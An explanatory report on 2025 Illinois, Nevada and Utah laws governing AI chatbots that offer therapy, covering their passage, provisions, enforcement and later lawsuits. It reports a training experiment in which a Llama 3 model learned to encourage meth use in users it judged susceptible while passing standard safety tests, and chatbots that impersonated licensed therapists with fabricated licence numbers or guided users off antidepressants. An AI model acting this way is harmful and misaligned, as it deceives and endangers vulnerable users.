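# The 2025 laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah on AI chatbots as therapists

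## Why did states begin to restrict chatbots that act as therapists?

In 2025 three US states passed laws on artificial-intelligence (AI) chatbots that offer mental-health care. The first was the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, which permits mental-health chatbots but regulates them. Utah's governor signed it on 25 March, and it took effect on 7 May. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), or AB 406, prohibits companies from offering AI systems programmed to provide professional mental-health care. Nevada's governor signed it on 5 June, and it took effect on 1 July. Illinois's HB 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, reserves therapy for licensed professionals and limits AI to a supporting role. The governor approved it on 1 August and it took effect the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's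 *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025).

Chatbots used as therapists run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. People turn to them partly because human care is scarce. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48% of Americans who need mental-health care receive it. The paper also cites a survey of US adults with diagnosed conditions who had used language models. Almost half had used one for mental-health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies.

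### A licensing system built for people

Each US state decides who may practise as a therapist by licensing psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists and similar professions. Licensing boards can discipline members of these professions who break the rules. Title protection reserves words such as "psychologist" for licence holders. Scope of practice is the set of services that a licence authorises, such as diagnosing and treating mental illness, and people without the licence may not provide them. Nevada law already barred unlicensed people from practising eight mental-health professions before 2025, according to the Nevada Legislature's digest of AB 406.

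This scheme is hard to apply to software, which has no degree for a board to check and no licence for it to revoke. Its maker can also describe it as a wellness product instead of a treatment. Nevada's drafters dealt with the problem by asking whether a service would count as professional care "if provided by a natural person". At a hearing in May 2025, Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) argued that neither he nor a senator could open a shop on the corner and claim to be a licensed social worker, yet somebody in a basement with an algorithm was advertising a clinical therapist (Nevada Legislature, *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education*, 2025).

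Federal law did not fill the gap. In *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by IGPA, a policy institute at the University of Illinois, the law professor explains that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices but does not review chatbots sold as "wellness" tools. A company can therefore sell such a chatbot without anyone outside the company knowing how it works or whether it is safe.

### Which chatbots raised the alarm

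A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT has many uses, including emotional support. A companion chatbot plays a character or keeps up a relationship with the user. A mental-health chatbot is one that a company offers as help with mental-health conditions, or that users would reasonably understand as such help. These categories overlap. Character.AI is a companion platform, but Moore and colleagues found that users had held nearly 20 million chats with one of its characters, "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy).

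The first case that Nevada's senators heard about also involved Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after using the service, and a wrongful-death suit followed that year. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the suit's allegations that the company's chatbots drew a boy into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, strengthened his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Although these are allegations, Tessyn Opferman, the social workers' lobbyist, told the story to the committee as fact, including a message that she attributed to the chatbot.

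Hillman added two cases. In one, a general-purpose Google chatbot told students who wanted help with homework to "please die". In the other, a Belgian man reportedly took his own life after long exchanges with a companion chatbot named Eliza. Opferman also named two apps, Earkick and Sintelly, which she said advertised themselves as therapists, but she cited no injury from either.

The most serious harms the committee heard about involved companion and general-purpose chatbots, while the objection to mental-health chatbots was mostly that they claimed a professional role without a licence. The Nevada bill targeted that claim, and its sponsor, Assemblymember Jovan Jackson, assured colleagues that people who wanted to be friends with an AI still could.

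In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, filed a complaint about therapist characters on companion platforms. It sent the complaint to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of every state and to the Federal Trade Commission. According to the federation's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), the coalition alleged that Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio enabled characters to impersonate licensed therapists, supply fabricated licence numbers and falsely promise confidentiality. The coalition wanted officials to enforce existing laws, which suggests that the problem was partly a lack of enforcement. The complaint came too late to affect the votes in Illinois, Nevada and Utah, because all three legislatures had finished with their bills by the end of May.

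### The "small hit of meth"

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) licenses therapists and enforces the new law. Its announcement of the signing, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), cites a news report of a therapist chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. The announcement links to The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), which took the exchange from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The example may have helped to promote the law, but the Post's story cannot have helped to pass it, because the date in its web address is 31 May 2025, one day after the Illinois legislature passed the bill.

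This advice came from an experiment, not a therapy app. The researchers invented the addict, Pedro, and Live Science's *Meth is what makes you able to do your job* identifies the chatbot as a version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Williams and colleagues started with a small Llama 3 model that had ordinary safety training and gave almost no problematic answers in therapy conversations. They then had it talk to simulated users played by another language model, which also rated the replies, in effect with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to give more replies like those that won approval and fewer like those that did not, and repeated the cycle. The simulated therapy users badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded replies that encouraged them, which the chatbot learned to give within a few rounds.

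Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to identify those users from background details and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Micah Carroll, a lead author, told The Washington Post that it recommended methamphetamine only when its "memory" showed that Pedro depended on its guidance. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, found no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

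This is good evidence that training on user approval can make a safe model dangerous to vulnerable people, and that routine testing can miss the change. It doesn't show how often therapy products on sale give such advice, because no real users took part and the simulated ones were designed to reward harm. Gerke mentions the methamphetamine line alongside chatbots' tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, but here the chatbot gave the kind of answer that its training had rewarded. That incentive links the experiment to commercial products. According to the Post, an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in the spring of 2025, after it had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, included versions of the same methods.

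### What direct tests found

Moore and colleagues provide better evidence on products that people could use. Their study appeared in April 2025, after Utah's governor had signed HB 452 and before the final votes in Illinois and Nevada. They used ten clinical guidelines and manuals to list what good therapy requires, then tested language models against parts of that list.

Moore and colleagues measured stigma by having the models read short descriptions of people with depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or everyday troubles, then answer survey questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers about the mental-health conditions 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75% of the time. None of the models did so for everyday troubles. I would not rely too heavily on these figures to judge how a chatbot treats a client,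 and the researchers caution that survey answers may not match other behaviour.

The other experiment was closer to a therapy session. A psychiatrist on the team helped to write ten messages from clients, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. In one, the client believes they are dead and is puzzled that people act normally around them. An appropriate reply tells the client that they are alive, but none of the language models did this. Overall, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for sixteen human therapists. On delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so about 45% of the time. The models had been given instructions that summarised the clinical guidelines, and they did much worse without them.

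Moore and colleagues sent the same ten messages to five chatbots then available to the public as therapy or support, which replied appropriately only about half the time. Noni, the only one from a dedicated therapy platform, scored lowest, at around 40%. Ten messages per chatbot are enough to show that serious failures were easy to find, but too few to rank the products.

Tests from January 2026 cover newer systems but measure different things. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to several models and counted how often each answered directly. Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, did so 11% of the time on average, compared with 19% for DeepSeek V3, 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and 27% for Kimi K2. OpenAI's GPT-5 series answered directly even more often. A lower rate is not always safer, because a direct answer to a low-risk question may be what the person needs. Still,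 Ash was the most cautious of the group, whereas in 2025 the commercial therapy bots had done worse than GPT-4o.

The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested companion chatbot characters, which at first discouraged a user from stopping medication abruptly. Later in the exchanges, two of them supported the user in tapering off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and supplied personalised plans for it, a kind of failure that a test would miss if it stopped after one reply.

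### How the bills passed

Utah's bill, HB 452, grew out of the state's experience with its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to both regulate AI and encourage its use. The office has four staff and offers therapists a 54-page guide to using AI, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. In the office's first year, lawmakers came to see mental health as a field where AI showed promise but needed extra rules, Utah News Dispatch's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) reports. That prompted Jefferson Moss, the Republican House majority leader, to sponsor the bill. Moss found the idea of a "therapist in your pocket" exciting when clinicians were scarce, but he worried about sensitive data, advertising and deception, which fits the bill's focus on consumer protection. Kirk Cullimore sponsored the bill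 in the Senate, and it passed unanimously. It went from introduction to signature in about six weeks, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025).

Social workers led the effort in Nevada. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the association's state chapter (NASW-NV), credits members with helping to draft the bill, and Opferman and Hillman presented it to the Senate committee. Every witness supported the bill, but some senators had doubts. Robin Titus, a physician, thought the duty to check AI-generated records was far too broad, and the final text limits that duty to billing and session files. Angela Taylor, who chaired the committee, worried that the state might shut out a helpful tool until the legislature next met, two years later. Opferman replied that lawmakers could revisit the law then. Open States' *AB 406* (2025) records votes of 42–0 in the Assembly and 20–1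 in the Senate.

Hillman told the Nevada committee that the same legislation was already moving through Illinois, where he also spoke for the association. Representative Bob Morgan, a Democrat, had filed the Illinois bill in January 2025, and Senator Ram Villivalam, also a Democrat, carried it in the Senate. IDFPR describes the act as a joint effort by the department, lawmakers and the association's Illinois chapter. Its announcement lists protecting the jobs of behavioural-health providers among the law's benefits, and Hillman had told Nevada's senators that their bill would protect licensed professionals. Patient safety was the main argument for the bills in both states, but the profession that helped write them also stood to gain.

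Nobody voted against the Illinois bill at any stage, but accounts differ on whether the vote was unanimous. The Illinois General Assembly's records show votes of 105–0 in the House on 7 April and 56–0 in the Senate on 22 May. On 30 May the House accepted the Senate's changes by 112–0, with one more member listed in the column that normally means "present".

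## What does each of the three laws forbid, require and allow?

### Illinois

The Illinois act regulates therapy as a service, so its main prohibition applies to people as well as software. Section 20(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars any individual, corporation or other entity from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The act defines therapy as any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and the word "improve" makes that definition very broad. The law firm Orrick advises companies that employ health coaches to confirm that coaching does not count as therapy, in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications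 for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025).

Under Section 20(b), a licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft treatment plans and recommendations, but only if the professional reviews and approves them. Therapeutic communication means an interaction "in a clinical or professional setting" intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. Even offering reassurance to a distressed client counts. Section 20(a) omits the words about setting, so a company cannot avoid the general ban just by showing that people use its app at home.

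Clinicians may use AI for two kinds of task, provided they keep full responsibility for the results and the data. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes preparing therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track progress (subject to a professional's review) and finding outside resources for clients.

Supplementary support also requires the patient's consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. The clinician must tell the patient in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the patient must agree in writing. Agreement on a screen is enough, but accepting general terms of use is not, and the patient can withdraw consent later. Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, tell clinicians that all supplementary support needs written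 consent, but the enacted text requires it only for recorded or transcribed sessions. Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, give an example of support that needs no consent, which is software that turns anonymised questionnaire scores into progress graphs.

Szoke and colleagues at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago also list uses whose legality under the act is uncertain. A therapist might have AI write a session summary that describes the patient's homework, or send a text message that praises the patient for doing it. Either could be therapeutic communication. Software that listens to a session and flags a possible suicide risk is harder to defend, because it may "detect emotions or mental states", which the act prohibits even with the patient's consent and a clinician's review. IDFPR's *Proposed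 Changes & Updates to Acts & Rules* listed no proposed rule under the act in November 2026, so no pending regulation would settle these points.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". A chatbot would probably not qualify for the first two exemptions, because the definitions require a religious leader or a person with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. The self-help exemption is therefore the relevant one for software. Clinical research has no exemption, although a bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create one for academic medical centres until 2030.

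### Are psychiatrists exempt in Illinois?

The act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists. It ends with any other professional authorised to provide therapy, "except for a physician", which excludes psychiatrists. Legislators left physicians out deliberately. The bill history in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) shows that a House committee removed licensed physicians from the definition in March 2025.

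Commentators, including the law firm Roetzel & Andress, treat this as exempting psychiatrists from the restrictions. Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, points out that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may see the same patient, yet only the psychologist faces greater liability for using AI in treatment. Chambers (2025), a psychiatry resident, links the exclusion to software that records appointments and drafts notes, which physicians would otherwise need written consent to use. The article, *Illinois' new AI therapy ban has a loophole*, says the state medical society appears to have objected to including physicians, but offers no direct evidence.

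The exemption makes sense under section 20(b), which binds only licensed professionals, but is hard to reconcile with section 20(a), which allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. Read literally, section 20(a) would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, even without AI. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant this, but a psychiatrist who wanted to offer patients an AI therapist could not safely rely on the exemption, because section 20(a) would still require a "licensed professional" to conduct the therapy.

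### Nevada

Nevada's AB 406 separately restricts what AI companies may claim and what they may supply. The enacted text prohibits a company from stating or implying that its AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or that users can obtain such care by talking to it. It also prohibits the company from presenting the system, or any feature or avatar of it, as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor.

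The company also may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to make these claims. If a chatbot unexpectedly claims to be a therapist, its maker has not obviously broken this rule, but that defence weakens if the maker learns of the problem and does not fix it.

Under the second prohibition, the company may not supply a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would be professional care if a natural person provided it, however the system is marketed. Professional care means the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illness or emotional or behavioural disorders, of the kind that licensed providers typically offer. This is narrower than the Illinois definition, which includes services that merely improve mental health. AB 406 does not define "specifically programmed". A developer can make a general language model act as a passable therapist with a paragraph of instructions,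 and it is unclear whether that would count as specific programming.

The self-help exception covers any "advertisement, statement or representation" about self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The next exception, for administrative tools used by clinicians, instead covers "offering or operating" an AI system. This difference suggests that the self-help exception protects a company's marketing but may not protect a product that in fact delivers treatment.

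Nevada's AB 406 forbids clinicians to use AI in connection with direct patient care. They may use it for administrative support, including scheduling, managing records, billing and organising session notes. They must comply with privacy law and independently check AI output used for billing or session files. The law has no patient-consent procedure, and a patient's agreement would not make a prohibited use lawful. Unlike the Illinois act, it expressly covers psychiatrists, as well as people training for the listed professions.

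Nevada's law is less clear on whether a therapist may have AI write notes from a recording. Its list of permitted tasks includes organising, tracking and managing notes, but not drafting them. However, the list is not exhaustive, and therapists must check any information that AI has "summarized" or "generated". This suggests that AI may draft notes if the therapist checks them.

Public schools, including charter schools, may not use AI to perform the mental-health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Staff may use AI for administrative tasks, or under a policy that the state's Department of Education must develop. The policy must include a way to check whether the AI is accurate and effective. AB 406 also bars people without a valid credential from calling themselves therapists or counsellors, and requires the state to publish advice for people who use AI when seeking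 mental-health help.

### Utah

Utah regulates a type of product instead of reserving a service for professionals. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the chapter of state law that HB 452 created, a mental-health chatbot must meet both parts of a definition:

- It uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential communications a person would have with a licensed therapist.
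- Its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat mental-health conditions.

The definition excludes technology that only provides scripted output, such as guided meditations, or only analyses a person's writing to connect them with a human therapist. It does not settle who the "supplier" is when one company builds a chatbot and another puts it on a website. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the law is aimed mainly at the website operator but finds the wording ambiguous (*Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law*, 2025).

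The chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user first gains access, at the start of any interaction after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell or share users' health information or anything they type. However, it may share health information that a healthcare provider requests with the user's consent, or that the user asks it to send to their health plan. It may also share health information with a contractor it needs to run the chatbot, if both follow federal health-privacy rules.

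The chatbot may advertise products during a conversation, but it must label each advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship behind it. The supplier may not use what someone has typed to choose which product to advertise or to tailor the advertisement. It also may not use those messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. A user who mentions insomnia should not see an advertisement for sleeping pills because of it, but the chatbot may still recommend a particular licensed therapist.

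None of these compulsory rules requires the chatbot to give good advice or respond properly to a suicidal user. Utah deals with clinical safety through an affirmative defence.

### What Utah's affirmative defence covers

The Utah Legislature's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2026), section 58-1-501 of the state code, prohibits people from practising a licensed profession, or claiming to practise one, without a licence. Unless another provision specifies otherwise, a person who breaks this rule is strictly liable in civil and administrative proceedings, so the state does not have to prove intent. A company whose chatbot provides therapy could therefore face a charge of unlicensed practice even if it made all the required disclosures.

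Section 58-60-118, which the Utah Legislature enacted as part of HB 452, gives the company a defence to that charge. The company must prove that it:

- created, maintained and implemented a written policy that meets the law's requirements;
- kept records of the chatbot's underlying models, training data, privacy compliance, data practices and continuing safety work;
- filed the policy with the state; and
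- was complying with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy must explain the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and describe how the company involves licensed therapists in development and review. It must also cover how users can report harmful interactions, how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. Aldhalimi notes that the law does not define meaningful clinical involvement, so a company might satisfy that requirement with little input from therapists. Companies that don't want the defence can skip these steps, so the safety measures are, as Aldhalimi observes, essentially voluntary.

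The most demanding requirement is that the company must test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed human would. The law does not specify which risks to measure, which therapists to use for comparison or how large a test must be. A company could model its test on Moore and colleagues' comparison with human therapists, but it would need a much larger test to show that its product is as safe as therapy.

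Companies file the policy with the Division of Professional Licensing, although some law firms have told clients that it goes to the Division of Consumer Protection. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026), the fee is $400, and a company that files an inadequate policy might not qualify for the defence. The company must also certify that its product meets the legal definition of a mental-health chatbot, which would make it hard to argue later that the disclosure, data and advertising rules do not apply.

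The defence applies only to charges under section 58-1-501. A company that sold users' messages to a data broker could not use its filed policy as a defence. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* wrongly describes the policy as a defence to violations of HB 452 itself. The policy must include procedures for complying with the disclosure, data and advertising rules, and the company must follow its policy to keep the defence. A company that broke one of those rules could therefore lose the defence and face a licensing charge as well.

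### Four products under the three laws

The table applies the enacted texts to four hypothetical products. "Unclear" means that the wording supports more than one answer.

| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold as an AI therapist | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, subject to HB 452 and licensing law |
| "Self-care" chatbot | Unclear | Unclear | Covered if it generates its replies and appears to help with mental-health conditions |
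| Companion character named "Therapist" | Unclear | Prohibited if the company named it; unclear if a user did | Unclear |
| General-purpose chatbot asked about depression | Unclear, but probably outside the ban | Generally outside the ban | Unclear |

**An app sold as an AI therapist** is the easiest case. In Illinois, its maker breaks the law by advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts. Hiring a psychologist to supervise the app would not make it legal, because the psychologist may not let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Aldhalimi adds that the act makes no exception for tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration. In Nevada, the marketing breaks the rule on claims, and the app also breaks the rule on systems if it is built to deliver therapy. Utah allows the app if it follows the disclosure, data and advertising rules, and the affirmative defence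 is available if the state alleges unlicensed practice.

**A "self-care" chatbot** might offer breathing exercises and talk users through a bad day, with a notice that it does not provide therapy. In Illinois, its maker would rely on the self-help exemption. But that exemption refers to "materials" and "resources", and it is unclear whether a chatbot that gives personal advice counts as either. The law firm Baker Donelson warns in *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* that promising "personalized coping advice" or "24/7 emotional support" may count as offering AI therapy. A disclaimer would help, but probably not if the rest of the advertising contradicted it.

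In Nevada, careful marketing could satisfy the rule on claims, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to review their disclaimers and terms of service as well as their advertisements. Compliance then depends on what the chatbot does. General encouragement is probably lawful, but a structured course of treatment for depression looks much more like professional care, whatever the company calls it. Utah's definition is easier to apply because it includes helping a user "manage" a mental-health condition. It covers a chatbot that generates its own replies and offers to help with anxiety disorders, even if its maker calls it self-care, but not an app that only plays recorded meditations.

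**A companion character named "Therapist"** most closely matches the wording of Nevada's law, which bars a company from presenting an avatar as a therapist. If the company created and named the character, it has broken that rule. If a user created and named it, as often happens on companion platforms, it is less clear that the company made the claim or knowingly caused it. Complaints about the character would make it harder for the company to argue that it didn't know.

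Illinois has no equivalent rule about avatars, so the question there is whether the platform is providing or offering therapy. The case that it is would be strong if a character claims to hold a licence and invites users to begin treatment, but not if the character plays a therapist in an obvious comedy. Utah's test is what a reasonable person would believe about the product, so the character's name, its description and any warnings would all matter. Utah's law does not specify whether to judge the character alone or the whole platform, and that choice could decide the case.

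**A general-purpose chatbot asked for help with depression** is the hardest case in Illinois. Section 20(a) prohibits providing or advertising therapy, and a reply that helps someone cope with depression could be a service provided to "improve" their mental health. Silverboard and Santana read the ban as covering autonomous AI systems that make recommendations about diagnosing, treating or improving a mental-health condition, which could include ChatGPT. That reading would extend the ban to almost any helpful answer about mental health. Aldhalimi reads the act as regulating clinical practice, not chatbots that consumers use outside it, but section 20(a) is not limited to clinics. The better argument is that a company does not provide therapy merely because its general-purpose product answers a question about depression, but this is not explicit in the act. The ban would apply if the company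 advertised the chatbot as a source of therapy.

Nevada's law is clearer because its ban applies to chatbots "specifically programmed" to provide mental-health care, which a chatbot built for many uses ordinarily is not. Its maker still must not present it as a therapist, and adding a special mode for treating depression could bring it within the ban.

Utah has no such test and no exemption for general-purpose chatbots. HB 452 might cover them, because a conversation about depression may resemble one with a therapist, and a reasonable person might believe that the chatbot can help a user manage a condition. But the law's definition describes a technology, not a single conversation, and most of what a general-purpose chatbot does has nothing to do with therapy. Even if HB 452 does not apply, another Utah law, SB 226, requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose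 it when someone clearly asks, according to *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025).

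## How are the laws enforced, and what has happened since?

State agencies enforce all three laws. None creates a private right of action, so a person harmed by a chatbot cannot sue for breach of these laws. They would have to bring an ordinary claim, such as wrongful death, as in the 2024 suit against Character.AI.

### Penalties and procedure

Section 30 of the Illinois act lets IDFPR investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation. IDFPR must hold a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, which can reach $10,000 per violation and depends on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The violator then has 60 days to pay the department. IDFPR's order counts as a court judgment, so it can collect the money without suing first. Section 30 does not mention injunctions, so the act gives IDFPR no express power to order a chatbot offline.

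Nevada's Division of Public and Behavioral Health may also investigate, but it must sue to recover a penalty. The maximum is higher, at $15,000 per violation, and the money goes to the State General Fund. Under the Nevada Legislature's text, this penalty applies to companies that make forbidden claims or supply forbidden systems, and to people who call themselves therapists without a valid credential. Clinicians who misuse AI with patients do not face this penalty, but their licensing boards can discipline them for unprofessional conduct. AB 406 sets no penalty for a public school that uses AI in place of a counsellor.

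Utah has the lowest fines but gives its enforcer the widest choice of remedies. The director of the Division of Consumer Protection can impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation without going to court. The division can also sue, with the attorney general's office as its lawyer. Under the Utah Legislature's chapter, a court may then:

- impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation;
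- issue an injunction;
- make the company give up money that it received in violation of the law; and
- order payment of that money to injured consumers.

If the division wins, the company must also pay the division's legal and investigative costs. A company that violates an administrative or court order faces a further penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. Fines and penalties go to a state fund for consumer-protection education and training. Of the three laws, only Utah's expressly allows money to go back to users. For a subscription app, the revenue the company gives up could easily exceed the fines.

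None of the three laws defines what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalties are hard to interpret. If an app provides AI therapy to 1,000 people in Illinois, its maker could owe at most $10,000 if offering the app is one violation, a small sum for a large company, or up to $10 million if each user counts separately.

### What reliance on complaints means

When the governor signed the act, IDFPR said that all confirmed violations would result in a fine. *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes a system in which the department investigates complaints from the public. The act allows the department to open an investigation on suspicion alone, but if it waits for complaints, it will learn of some kinds of violations much more often than others.

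Advertising violations are the easiest to catch because anyone can see the advertisements, and therapists and their associations have a reason to report a company that claims to do their job. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and users who like the chatbot have little reason to report it. A user with delusions may not recognise that a reply made them worse. Patients may also not know that their therapist is using AI, for example to detect emotions in a recorded session. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore probably do more to change how companies market AI therapy than to reveal bad treatment.

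### Enforcement to date

It is not known whether any of the three states has penalised anyone under its law. A general web search up to early December 2026 found no case or fine under the Illinois act. The search did not cover IDFPR's enforcement reports or the records of the Nevada and Utah agencies, where a small case would be most likely to appear.

There is more evidence of preparation in Utah than in Illinois. Utah's licensing division has published the form for companies that want the affirmative defence, while Illinois still has no proposed rule. Nevada's AB 406 requires public advice and a school policy but sets no deadline for them, and it is unclear whether the state's agencies have finished them.

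The main provisions seem to have stayed the same since 2025. Moen (2026) checked the laws against official sources in October 2026 for *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for the app maker Veisund, and listed the same main prohibitions and maximum penalties. The states may have made smaller amendments, though Nevada has had the least opportunity because its legislature does not meet again in regular session until 2027.

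### How Ash and Earkick responded

Some companies changed their behaviour without being fined. The company behind Ash, a mental-health chatbot, blocked users in Illinois and asked them to write to their legislators. According to Particle.news, the block was to last until the compliance requirements became clearer.

Earkick kept its chatbot but changed its website's description of it from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The social workers' lobbyist had complained to Nevada's senators about claims like the old description.

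Earkick's new description helps it comply with Nevada's rule on claims, but the chatbot itself may still be unlawful in Nevada or Illinois. If Earkick changed only its wording, users would be less likely to mistake the chatbot for a professional but would receive the same advice.

Ash's response had a larger effect on users, who lost access to a product that might have been helping them. The law's merits depend heavily on whether those users then went to a therapist, to ChatGPT or to nobody, which can't be determined from the block alone. It is also unclear whether Ash has since returned to Illinois or whether Earkick still uses its new description.

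### Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 under the state's existing medical-licensing law. A central part of the state's case was that a character had supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. A task force in Pennsylvania's Department of State had begun looking in February for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026), a Spotlight PA news report.

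Spotlight PA then tried a similar test elsewhere, using a list of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots that it compiled from online articles and message boards. A reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, typed a description to create a doctor, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted.

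The reporter found the problem beyond Character.AI, and without special access. The test does not show how often ordinary users encounter such claims, because the reporter was trying to elicit them and sometimes created the doctor character. Who created the character could also matter in court, where a company might argue that the chatbot only played a role the user wrote. That argument is weaker when the chatbot makes up a licence number, since the user did not supply it.

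Pennsylvania's approach has two advantages over waiting for complaints under a new law. Its investigators looked for violations themselves, and it is easier to prove that a licence number is false than that a conversation amounted to therapy. But Illinois's act also prohibits an app from treating someone's depression while openly identifying itself as an unlicensed AI, which a case based on false credentials would not cover.

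### The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker

It is unclear how far Pennsylvania's suit has progressed, and the company's bankruptcy now complicates it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Chapter 11 allows a company to reorganise or sell its business under a court's supervision. Filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for states enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania could therefore probably still seek an order against Character.AI, although it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

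Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, including those of Pennsylvania, Illinois, Nevada and Utah, submitted a notice to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny explains that the notice warns potential buyers about unresolved safety and privacy problems and reserves the states' right to object later, but is not a lawsuit or a formal objection to a sale. The notice also puts the service's audience at more than 20 million monthly active users.

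The attorneys general were concerned that a buyer of Character.AI would acquire users' private conversations, which the Illinois Attorney General said cover mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. A new owner could also reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on what minors could do on the service. The states' investigation, which began after the 2024 lawsuit over a death, had found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law.

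Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia then opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, urged the court to change the terms of the auction.

Of the three 2025 laws, Utah's is the most relevant to a sale of user data in bankruptcy. It bans selling what users type and makes no exception for bankruptcy. But it may not cover a companion platform with therapist characters, so someone who confided in a character called "Therapist" may have less protection than someone who told the same things to a therapy app.

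### The laws that other states passed in 2026

At least five more states passed laws on AI and therapy in 2026. Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine followed Illinois in prohibiting companies from offering therapy unless a professional provides it. Tennessee and Colorado regulate what companies claim about their chatbots, and Colorado also restricts clinicians.

| State | May a company offer AI therapy? | Does the law restrict clinicians' use of AI? | What can happen to a company that breaks the law? |
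|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Not banned, but it may not claim that the AI is a mental-health professional | No | $5,000 per violation; private lawsuits |
| Rhode Island | No | Yes, less strictly than Illinois | Investigation, but the act names no fine |
| Vermont | No | Yes, a professional must review and approve the care | Action by the attorney general; private lawsuits |
| Colorado | Not banned, but it may not claim to provide psychotherapy | Yes | Action under consumer-protection law |
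| Maine | No | Yes, much as in Illinois | Action under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |

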